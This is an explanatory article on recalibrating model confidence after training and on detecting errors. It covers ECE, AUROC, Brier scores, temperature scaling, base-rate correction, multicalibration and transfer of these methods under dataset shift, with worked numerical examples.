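# Correcting a Model's Confidence After Training and Detecting Its Errors: Methods and How Well They Transfer to New Tasks

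## Confidence, entropy, calibration and error detection

A neural network that sorts images or answers questions can attach a confidence to each output, a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability that the output is correct. People who deploy such models use confidence to decide which outputs to accept, which to send to a person, and when the model should abstain (decline to answer) because an error is too likely. But confidence often doesn't match accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured networks that classify images and documents, and typically found an average gap of 4 to 10 percentage points between the two. The gap can be larger for language models. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested five open-weight models on seven benchmark tasks and found average gaps of 11 to 26 points.

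Recalibration and error detection both leave the model unchanged. Recalibration adjusts the model's confidence afterwards, using a function fitted on labelled examples, so that 0.95 might become 0.70. An error detector is a separate classifier trained to predict whether the model's output is wrong. Many error detectors are probes, which are small, often linear classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. Both methods need labelled examples from a particular task, and it is harder to determine whether they work on other tasks than on that one.

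### From raw scores to probabilities

A classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Logits can have any size and sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier picks the first class, and its confidence is usually defined as the largest probability, here 0.665.

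The maximum probability ignores how the other classes share the remaining 0.335. Entropy takes that into account. It measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all the classes. With natural logarithms, the example gives 0.271 + 0.344 + 0.217 = 0.832. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and for three classes it peaks at log 3, or 1.099, when they are equally probable. If the second class in the example had all the remaining probability, the maximum probability would still be 0.665, but the entropy would fall to 0.638. Two predictions with the same confidence can therefore differ in entropy, and some recalibration methods use this difference.

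A language model runs the same computation at every step of its answer, with tokens (the words and word fragments in its vocabulary) as the classes. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.684. This is the probability that the model produces exactly that string, not the probability that the string is true. If a correct answer can be worded in five ways, those wordings split the probability between them, and long answers score low because the product has more factors.

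A common remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities, but the choice of tokens matters a good deal. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a small model write its answers in a fixed format. The score separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well when they averaged over only the tokens of the short answer, with an AUROC of 0.80 (explained below; 0.5 is chance). When they averaged over everything the model wrote, including the formatting and a longer explanation, the AUROC was 0.64.

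When the model must choose from a fixed set of labels, Xie and colleagues divide the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all permitted labels. If the only permitted labels are "Yes" and "No", with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the confidence in "Yes" is 0.75. For open-ended answers, they ask the model whether its answer is correct, then apply the same division to the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. How much the division helps depends on the model. It raised the average AUROC of Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) from 0.54 to 0.75 but barely changed that of GLM-4.

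### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If the confidence is well calibrated, about 80 of 100 outputs with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones, regardless of its absolute values. A score can have either without the other. For example, suppose a model gets six of ten questions right, and three methods assign confidence to the answers.

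| Method | Confidence of the six correct answers | Confidence of the four wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.6 for all | 0.6 for all | 0 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 for all | 0.85 for all | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Two-level | 0.8 for four, 0.4 for two | 0.8 for one, 0.4 for three | 0 | 0.71 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts outputs into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

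ECE = Σ (share of outputs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

With ten bins of width 0.1, the flat method's answers all fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is zero. The overconfident method's answers fall in two bins. The six answers with a confidence of 0.95 are all right and the four with a confidence of 0.85 are all wrong, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. The two-level method also has an ECE of zero, since four of its five answers at 0.8 are right, as are two of its five at 0.4.

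AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher error score (equivalently, lower confidence) than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The flat method ties on all 24, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. The overconfident method orders every pair correctly, so its AUROC is 1. The two-level method orders 12 pairs correctly and 2 incorrectly and ties on 10, so its AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

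With real scores, too, a lower ECE can come with a lower AUROC. Alves and Vermeersch asked their model to state a confidence with each answer. The stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.07, but its AUROC was 0.57, and it took just eight different values across 10,705 answers. They also trained a linear probe on the model's last layer, and it had an ECE of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.88. They then looked for a threshold above which 95% of answers would be correct. The probe had one that 62% of the answers passed, but the stated confidence had none.

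Even with an AUROC well above chance, a model that abstains to reduce errors can lose many of its correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a base error rate (the share of its outputs that are wrong) of 25%. To bring the error rate down to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and it became negligible only from 0.95 up. In the published results they reviewed for factual questions, most methods scored between 0.70 and 0.85. Xie and colleagues reached 0.91 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, but they did so by fine-tuning the model on data that included that benchmark.

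### The weaknesses of ECE, and the Brier score

ECE depends on the choice of bins. With five bins of width 0.2 in the ten-answer example, all the overconfident method's answers are in one bin, with a mean confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.6. The ECE for the same answers is then 0.31 instead of 0.37. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, going from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value, because most of the model's stated confidences were one of a few numbers, such as 95 and 100.

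Errors inside a bin can also cancel out. In an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024), half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.35 and half 0.65, while the true rate for each half is 0.5. The bin contributes nothing to the ECE, although every prediction in it is off by 0.15.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) reports that bins holding equal numbers of outputs reduce the bias but become very wide where outputs are sparse. It also reports that measured ECE shrinks as the test set grows, even when the model's calibration stays the same. When two tasks are compared, a small target dataset can therefore make a correction look worse than it is.

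The more basic problem is that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, which is a measure whose expected value is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that giving every input the overall frequency produces perfectly calibrated predictions that carry no information. The flat method does this, and any classifier would get an ECE of zero if each of its confidences were replaced with its average accuracy. A fall in ECE after recalibration is therefore weak evidence unless one also knows how the spread of the scores changed.

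Researchers usually report the Brier score as a complement. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct output as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and it is a proper scoring rule. Lower is better. The flat method scores 0.24, the overconfident one 0.29 and the two-level one 0.20. The score splits into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

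Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level lies from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the base error rate and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three methods. The two-level method has a reliability term of 0 and a resolution of 0.04, which gives a Brier score of 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20. The overconfident method has the highest resolution possible here, 0.24, but its reliability term of 0.29 more than cancels it.

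The split can reveal differences that ECE does not show. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three confidence signals had statistically indistinguishable ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043, yet one had more than double the resolution of another. Each signal's ECE was computed on a different set of questions, however, so the three values are not strictly comparable. Brier scores are also hard to compare across tasks because the uncertainty term depends on the base error rate, so a score of 0.20 can be good on one task and poor on another.

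### What each repair can do to the ranking

The overconfident method is easy to fix, because a function that maps 0.95 to 1 and 0.85 to 0 brings its ECE to zero. No function can improve the flat method's ranking, because its ten confidence values are equal and any function would map them all to the same number.

In general, applying a strictly increasing function to every score leaves AUROC unchanged. Such a function always gives a larger output for a larger input, so it preserves the order of every pair of scores, including ties, and AUROC depends only on these comparisons. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives the proof, with the caveat that a function with flat stretches can change AUROC by creating ties. For example, mapping both 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.6 turns the two-level method into the flat one and lowers its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.50.

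Platt scaling, an older recalibration method, multiplies a classifier's raw score by one fitted number, adds another and converts the result into a probability. When Alves and Vermeersch applied it to their probe, the ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006 and the Brier score fell from 0.16 to 0.09. The original Brier score was no better than that of a constant guess. The AUROC stayed at 0.88.

Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number before the softmax, mostly behaves the same way, but with three or more classes it isn't strictly a function of the maximum probability. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give an example in which two inputs have maximum probabilities of 0.576 and 0.512. Dividing the logits by 3 changes these to 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses their order. Logits of (1, 0, 0) and (3, 2.9, 0) reproduce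 these figures. The second input has one class close to the top one and another far behind, and dividing by 3 lowers its maximum probability less than the first input's. Such swaps are rare in practice, and in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking.

A correction that varies from input to input can change the AUROC, because it can treat two outputs with the same confidence differently. Suppose a rule lowers the confidence of long answers to 0.3, and exactly one of the two-level method's answers at 0.8 is long. The AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.88 if that answer is the wrong one, and falls to 0.56 if it is one of the correct ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) likewise notes that corrections based on response length may re-rank the candidates, with no guarantee of a better order.

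Methods that give each prediction its own temperature can change how predictions rank by confidence. Error detectors have even more freedom to change the ranking, since they replace the old score altogether. On a new task, a correction that depends on the input can therefore worsen both calibration and ranking, while a strictly increasing correction can worsen calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged.

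### New datasets, new tasks, new models

Transfer means taking a correction or detector fitted on labelled examples from one task (the source task) and using it on another (the target task) without refitting it. How hard transfer is depends on what differs between the two tasks.

The mildest change is a new dataset of the same kind. Alves and Vermeersch fitted their probe almost entirely on SQuAD, where the answer to each question appears in a given passage, and then applied it to six other sets of questions with passages. The average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.88 on the original data. The probe's ranking of answers held up better than its threshold. Of the answers that scored above 0.5, 88% were correct, down from 95%. Even with a threshold chosen on the new data, the probe could accept only 21% of answers at 95% accuracy, down from 62%. Part of the drop comes from the model itself,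 which got 35% of the new questions wrong, compared with 19% before.

A new kind of task is a bigger change, for example from finding an answer in a passage to solving an arithmetic problem, or from multiple choice to free text. Both the form of the output and what counts as an error change. Alves and Vermeersch state that they did not test transfer to new kinds of task. They do report a result on 164 questions from TruthfulQA, which has no passage and offers common misconceptions as wrong options. The probe's AUROC on these questions was 0.62 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.70). This is only weak evidence, because the sample is small and the training data included a few hundred TruthfulQA questions.

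A probe usually can't be applied unchanged to a new model, even if the task stays the same. The probe above has a weight for each of the 2,304 numbers in one model's last layer, and another model may have a different count, or the same count with different meanings. A recalibration function transfers more easily because it needs only logits or a confidence value. So does a detector that takes only text as input, and Alves and Vermeersch built several of these for models whose internals are not public. These detectors reached an AUROC of 0.80 on the source datasets, well below the probe's 0.88.

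## Why a correction fitted on one task can fail on another

A correction or detector can run unchanged on a new task and still give the wrong probabilities. The mildest cause is a different base error rate. A score can also mean something different on the new task, and a detector may have learned a feature that correlates with errors only in the source task.

### A different base error rate

Suppose a detector flags 70% of a model's wrong outputs and 10% of its correct ones on every task. On the source task, 20% of the outputs are wrong. Of 100 outputs, the detector flags 14 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 correct ones, so a flagged output has a 64% chance of being wrong (14 of 22). That chance falls to 27% (3.5 of 13) on a task where 5% of the outputs are wrong, and rises to 88% (35 of 40) where 50% are wrong.

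Bayes' rule gives the general form. The odds of error are the probability of an error divided by the probability of a correct output. For an output with score s,

odds of error given s = [P(s | error) / P(s | correct)] × base odds of error

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often wrong outputs get this score than correct ones do. If it is the same on both tasks, dividing the target's equation by the source's cancels it:

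target odds given s = source odds given s × (target base odds / source base odds)

The flag has a likelihood ratio of 7, meaning it is 7 times as likely to appear on a wrong answer as on a correct one. On the source task, the base error rate is 20%, so the odds of error are 1/4 before the flag and 7 × 1/4 = 1.75 after it, which is a probability of 64%. On a task with a 5% error rate, the same likelihood ratio raises the odds from 1/19 to 7/19, or about 0.37, which is a probability of 27%.

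| Base error rate | Flagged outputs that are wrong | Unflagged outputs that are wrong | AUROC | ECE with the source task's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 1.7% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 20% (source) | 64% | 7.7% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 50% | 88% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

AUROC stays the same because it compares wrong and correct outputs in pairs, regardless of how many there are of each. The ranking therefore transfers perfectly, but the calibration fails, which affects decisions. A rule that rejects any output with more than a 50% chance of error should reject flagged outputs on the source task but accept them on a task where the base error rate is 5%. Correcting the calibration requires only the target's base error rate. The correction multiplies all the odds by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking.

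### A score that changes its meaning

The repair works only if the likelihood ratio at every score is the same on both tasks. This condition fails when a model is confidently wrong about unfamiliar material. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.6. On the source task both values are accurate, so 75% of the answers are right. On the target task the split is the same, but only 50% of the answers at 0.9 are right, compared with 60% of those at 0.6, so the base error rate rises from 25% to 45%.

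Applying the formula with the exact new rate changes the confidences from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.79 and 0.38, and raises the ECE from 0.20 to 0.25. The formula lowers both confidences, but 0.6 was still accurate and 0.9 needed a much larger cut. No strictly increasing function can fix this, because the answers with the higher score are now the less accurate ones. Temperature scaling also cannot adjust the two groups of answers separately.

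Knowing the new base error rate doesn't determine which correction to use, because several transformations of the original probabilities can match that rate (Tasche, 2025, *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*). For example, one could multiply all the odds by a constant or add a constant to all the probabilities. The choice depends on what one assumes has changed.

Confident error is a milder problem when models answer multiple-choice questions in new languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points outside English, but confidence fell by only 1.8. On reasoning questions both fell by 1.4 points, so the mismatch came from knowledge questions. AUROC also fell, from 0.889 to 0.867, which a change in the base error rate alone would not cause.

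A fitted correction can be worse than no correction when applied to new data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests a method that uses agreement between a model's answers instead of labels. One variant, which relied on token probabilities, was well calibrated on the data it was fitted on. When applied to a different mathematics dataset, it was less well calibrated than the raw token probabilities, apparently because the relation between token probability and agreement varies between datasets.

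The meaning of a score can also change when the mix of errors changes, even if the detector handles each kind of error as before. A detector that flags 90% of arithmetic slips and 50% of invented facts will flag 70% of errors when the two are equally common, but only 50% on a task where all the errors are invented facts. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* addresses this by splitting each class into unknown subclasses and estimating how their proportions have changed, but this helps only if the target task contains no new kind of error.

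### Features that go with errors only in the source task

An error detector learns whatever features separate wrong outputs from correct ones in its training data, and these may have nothing to do with why the outputs are wrong. For example, the training data might come equally from two tasks, the first with an error rate of 60% and the second with 10%. A classifier that only recognises which task an output comes from, and gives higher error scores to outputs from the first, has an AUROC of 0.77 on the combined data but 0.5 within either task. Detectors trained on RAGTruth, a benchmark that mixes several text-generation tasks, learned a shortcut of this kind.

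Held-out examples from the same mixture won't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works on them too. On a new task, the feature may be equally common among wrong and correct outputs. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and with a base error rate of 20%, a flagged output has a 20% chance of being wrong instead of 64%. The feature may even be more common among correct outputs. If wrong answers to trivia questions tend to be long, for example, a detector may learn to flag long answers. On arithmetic problems, long answers may be correct more often because they work out all the steps, in which case the detector's AUROC would be below 0.5.

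If a detector's score doesn't track errors on the new task, recalibration can't add the missing information. The detector has to be retrained, and this works only if its inputs contain a feature that tracks those errors.

### Correcting for the base rate without labels

When only the base rate has changed, unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes a procedure that works for any set of classes, including "wrong" and "correct". It starts from the source task's class frequencies, corrects every probability with Bayes' rule, averages the corrected probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies settle. This is a form of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which searches for the frequencies that make the new data most likely.

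In the flag example, suppose the detector flags 13% of the target task's outputs. At a base error rate of 20%, a flagged output has a 64% chance of being an error and an unflagged one has a 7.7% chance. Averaging these chances over all outputs gives a new estimate of 15%. Repeating the calculation with each new estimate gives 12%, then 10%, and the estimate settles at 5%, the only error rate at which this detector would flag 13% of outputs.

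Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on equal numbers from two classes and tested them on artificial data in which one class made up 10%. The procedure estimated that class's frequency at 14.7%, and correcting with this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Correcting with the true frequency gave 94.0%. On a diabetes dataset, the procedure raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%. When the class frequencies were the same in training and testing, the correction lowered accuracy very slightly, so they recommend using a likelihood-ratio test to decide whether to apply it.

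The EM procedure requires source probabilities that are roughly right, inputs within each class that look the same as before, and enough new data. The second requirement can be relaxed a little. According to *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017), EM also finds the true class frequencies when the inputs within each class change, as long as the ratio between the two classes' densities stays the same.

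The requirement that the source probabilities be right matters greatly for language models. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, resampled five labelled datasets so that only the class frequencies changed. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over options the user supplies. Since Jev had no training data for these tasks, they used its average prediction on a development set as the starting frequencies. EM reduced Jev's ECE by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets where it was initially worst calibrated, and had no significant effect on the other three. Recalibration on labelled data with the original class frequencies helped far more, because most of the error was there before the frequencies changed.

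### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Suppose the detector flags 22% of outputs on the source task and 40% on a new task. We can see this increase without labels, but it has at least three possible explanations.

| What changed | Base error rate | Flagged outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the base error rate | 50% | 88% |
| Only the mix of outputs; flagged and unflagged ones are wrong as often as before | 30% | 64% |
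| Only the flagging of correct outputs, from 10% to 32.5% | 20% | 35% |

EM is always based on the first explanation. If the third is true, EM raises the estimate for flagged outputs from 64% to 88%, although the correct value is 35%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that this limit is general. Even with complete knowledge of the source task and of the target's inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target without assumptions that fix how labels depend on inputs there. Their estimator sets a score threshold so that the share of source outputs below it equals the source error rate, then uses the share of target outputs below the same threshold as its estimate of the target error rate. It was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on a range of image and language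 benchmarks, but as they acknowledge, it must fail on some shifts. Like any method that uses only the scores, it would miss the rise from 25% to 45% in the example of the confidently wrong model, because the scores have the same distribution on both tasks.

The same problem limits methods that offer guarantees. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) considers methods that return a set of labels meant to contain the right one with a stated probability. Without target labels or structural assumptions, a method that achieves this probability on every possible target task must, in the worst case, return nearly all the labels. The proof uses a target task whose labels are random, which can't be detected from the unlabelled inputs.

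### How many labels a base-rate correction needs

Checking n randomly chosen outputs by hand gives an estimate of the base error rate, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. At a true rate of 20%, the margin is 8 percentage points with 100 checked outputs and 4 with 400. In the flag example, these margins put the chance that a flagged output is wrong between 49% and 73% with 100 checked outputs, and between 57% and 69% with 400. The rate of rare errors is harder to estimate, because 100 outputs with a 5% error rate contain only about five errors.

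When few examples are labelled, a classifier's scores on unlabelled examples can improve estimates of its performance. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) uses the labels to learn how to correct the scores, then averages the corrected scores over the unlabelled data. With as few as ten labels, this gave much more accurate estimates for demographic groups than the labels alone.

Choosing a new threshold takes a similar number of labels. *Lost in Translation* aimed for 95% accuracy among accepted answers in each language, and thresholds chosen with 50, 200 and 500 labelled items achieved 93.7%, 94.7% and 94.9%. Keeping accuracy near that target meant rejecting more answers in some languages, with 85% accepted in English, 73% across languages and 60% in Tamil.

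### Multicalibration

Another approach is to require the correction to calibrate the model on each type of question in the source task, not only on average. A model might have a confidence of 0.7 on every question, and be right on 90% of questions about state capitals and 50% of requests for academic citations. With equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated. If citations make up 80% of the questions on a new task, its accuracy falls to 58% but its confidence stays at 0.7. If the correction had assigned 0.9 to capitals and 0.5 to citations, the model would be calibrated on any mixture of the two.

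Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) called this stronger property multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. It requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. Each group must be large enough, and membership must be computable from the data. The usual algorithm repeatedly finds the group and confidence level with the worst mismatch between confidence and accuracy, then shifts the confidence there to match the accuracy, until no large mismatch remains.

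The contrast between capitals and citations comes from *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024), which formed groups by clustering similar prompts or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics. On law questions from MMLU, the best version of this method reduced the average squared calibration error from 0.126 to 0.0085. Rescaling all the scores with two fitted numbers reduced it to 0.0096, so the groups added little. They helped more on computer science questions, where the error was 0.025 with groups and 0.037 with rescaling.

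The case for transfer comes from Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability*, published in 2022. Let Y be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, let p be the confidence, and let w(x) be how many times more common input x is on the target task than on the source task. If the chance of a correct output for a given input is the same on both tasks, then

target average of (Y − p) = source average of w(x) × (Y − p)

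Multicalibration, in the version Kim and colleagues use, keeps the right-hand side close to zero for every weighting function in a chosen collection. If w is in the collection, average confidence on the target will be close to accuracy, even if no one has seen the target in advance. If the collection only contains an approximation of w, the error grows with the mismatch. Kim and colleagues fitted a model on one US health survey, where the death rate was 27.7%, and used it to predict mortality in another, where the rate was 17.6%. Multicalibration cut the error in the overall mortality estimate from 1.1 points to 0.5. In simulated shifts on voting data, however, a version built with decision trees had considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic formula. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, prove more general guarantees, which also depend on how well the learned functions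 can represent w.

The stronger property also requires more labels. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that halving the calibration error takes roughly eight times as many labels when the number of groups can grow as the tolerance shrinks, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. Adding source labels doesn't help with material that appears only in the target task. A trivia dataset, for example, has no arithmetic examples to reweight, so w doesn't exist for arithmetic inputs and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

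## A single temperature tested on shifted images

Temperature scaling often fails to transfer to new kinds of images, even when the classes stay the same. It fits a single number, which is usually enough to bring an image classifier's confidence close to its accuracy on images like those used for fitting. On images from a different scanner or under heavy cloud, the same number may not improve the match between confidence and accuracy, or may make it worse.

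### Four standard methods

Recalibration methods fit a function on a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the model did not train on. Platt scaling is for problems with two classes and turns the model's raw score z into

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

with the values of a and b that minimise the log loss on the calibration set. The log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct label. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.3, a score of 3 gives a probability of 0.77 instead of 0.95.

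Histogram binning sorts the calibration outputs into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the share of outputs in its bin that are correct. If 150 of the 200 outputs with a confidence above 0.9 are correct, every later output in that range gets a confidence of 0.75.

Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it fits the edges of the steps to the data, and the function never falls as confidence rises. Suppose three groups of outputs, equal in size, have confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and accuracies of 60%, 75% and 71%. Histogram binning would give the third group a lower value than the second. Isotonic regression merges these two groups and gives both 0.73, so their outputs become tied.

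With more than two classes, the usual approach is to fit one such function per class and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This can change which class has the highest probability. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that histogram binning raised one network's error rate from 28% to 35%.

Temperature scaling avoids this problem. With a positive temperature T, its formula is

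qₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class never changes. A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and one below 1 concentrates them. For logits of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.441 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 1.020 |
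| Very large | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.099 |

### How the temperature is determined

The fitted T is the one that minimises the log loss on the calibration set. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a simple condition:

average logit of the correct class = average of Σ qₖzₖ

The right-hand side is the expected logit of the correct class if the probabilities were accurate. Suppose every input in a calibration set of 100 has the logits 2, 1 and 0, in varying order. The correct class has the logit 2 in 51 cases, 1 in 30 and 0 in 19, so its average logit is 1.32. With the unscaled probabilities, the expected logit is 1.58, which is too high. At T = 2 it is 1.32, which matches the average, so the fitted temperature is 2. The confidence is then 50.6%, close to the accuracy of 51%.

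Guo and colleagues prove that temperature scaling gives the calibration inputs the probabilities with the highest total entropy among all those that satisfy this condition. The proof attaches a Lagrange multiplier λ to the condition and maximises the entropy. At the maximum, log qₖ equals λzₖ plus a term that is the same for all classes of an input. Making the probabilities add up to 1 then gives the softmax with T = 1/λ. The calibration labels therefore affect the result only through the mean logit of the correct class.

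In 2017, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013. Matrix scaling, which replaces T with a full matrix of weights, left the same network worse calibrated than before because it overfitted, with 10,100 parameters to fit on 5,000 images. They concluded that miscalibration in these networks was simple enough for one number to correct.

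A much larger comparison, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), broadly supports smooth functions like this one. It tested dozens of recalibration methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of dataset and model, covering image and tabular data. Smooth functions did better than binning, and general-purpose learners such as boosted trees were not competitive. The main measure was the reduction in Brier score. No function of the class probabilities can add information about the classes, so any reduction must come from better calibration.

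Both comparisons fit and test each correction on the same dataset, and Guo and colleagues state this as an assumption. The comparisons therefore don't show whether a fitted temperature transfers to a different dataset.

### Why a fitted temperature cannot follow a shift

Suppose the images in the example become blurred. The logits are still 2, 1 and 0, but the correct class now has logit 2 in only 40 of 100 cases, logit 1 in 35 cases and logit 0 in 25. Its average logit falls to 1.15. A temperature of about 4.4 would restore the balance and give a confidence of 0.41. But only labels for the blurred images could reveal the change, and T was fitted without them. It therefore stays at 2, and the confidence stays at 0.51 while the accuracy is 40%.

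Blur usually changes the logits too, so confidence may fall without any change in temperature. Temperature scaling preserves this drop but can't correct it if it is too small. Choosing a temperature of 4.4 in advance doesn't help either, because the model would then be underconfident on clean images, with a confidence of 0.41 and an accuracy of 51%. No single temperature suits both clean and blurred images when the same logits go with different accuracies on each.

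*Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, 2021) found that existing methods left networks highly overconfident on shifted data. It proposed distorting the calibration images before fitting, which substantially improved calibration under shift. The method works only to the extent that the distortions resemble the shift that later occurs.

### A temperature set by the energy of the logits

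Another approach is to let the temperature vary from input to input. Some methods set it from the entropy of the prediction. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, used a quantity called the energy:

E = −log Σ exp(zₖ)

Energy contains information that the softmax discards. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give identical probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax, but their energies are −2.41 and −12.41. If a network tends to produce large logits for familiar inputs, the energy can distinguish two predictions with the same confidence and entropy.

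The method starts from the ordinary fitted temperature, T₀. It then fits two bell curves to the energies in the calibration data. The curve P₁ describes the correct predictions. P₂ describes the wrong ones, together with a set of images that have nothing to do with the task. The temperature for an input with energy E is

T = T₀ − θ₁P₁(E) + θ₂P₂(E)

When θ₁ and θ₂ are positive, an energy typical of correct predictions lowers the temperature and raises the confidence, and an energy typical of errors does the opposite. Kim and Kwon fit both numbers by minimising the squared error between the probabilities and the labels. They label the unrelated images zero for every class. Since probabilities must add up to 1, an equal probability for each class is the closest the model can get to that label.

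Energy-based scaling achieved the best results of its time on artificially corrupted versions of standard image datasets. But it had an advantage because, unlike competing methods, it also learned from unrelated images.

### Eight tasks with real shifts

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested whether the energy or the extra images made the difference. They used eight tasks in which the shift comes from real differences between image collections.

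| Task | Classes | Source images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease in chest X-rays | 2 | One collection | Another, with different scanners and patients |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 5 | One collection | Two from other countries, with different equipment |
| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | One scanner model | Five other models, and another image type |
| Tumours in tissue samples | 2 | Three hospitals | Two hospitals with different staining |
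| Animals in camera-trap photos | 182 | One set of locations | Other locations |
| Living17 (animals) | 17 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| Entity30 (animals and objects) | 30 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| DomainNet (everyday objects) | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings and sketches |

For each task, they trained six network architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four or five foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images. They did this with each of five training losses, producing 420 models in total. They then compared ten post-hoc methods.

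To separate the effect of energy-based scaling from that of the unrelated images, they tested energy-based scaling, temperature scaling, isotonic regression and a hybrid of the last two, each with and without the images. The images were photographs of textures, the same set for every task, including the medical ones. For the standard methods, each texture image got a label that spread the probability equally over all classes. The number of texture images was about 10% of the size of the calibration set.

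On shifted data, methods fitted with texture images had the lowest ECE and Brier scores on all eight tasks, regardless of the network's training loss. Roschewitz and colleagues found no significant differences between the methods once they took the texture images into account. Plain temperature scaling with texture images was at least as good as energy-based scaling and gave the most consistent results. For the fine-tuned foundation models, it had the best average calibration over shifted and unshifted data on six of the eight tasks.

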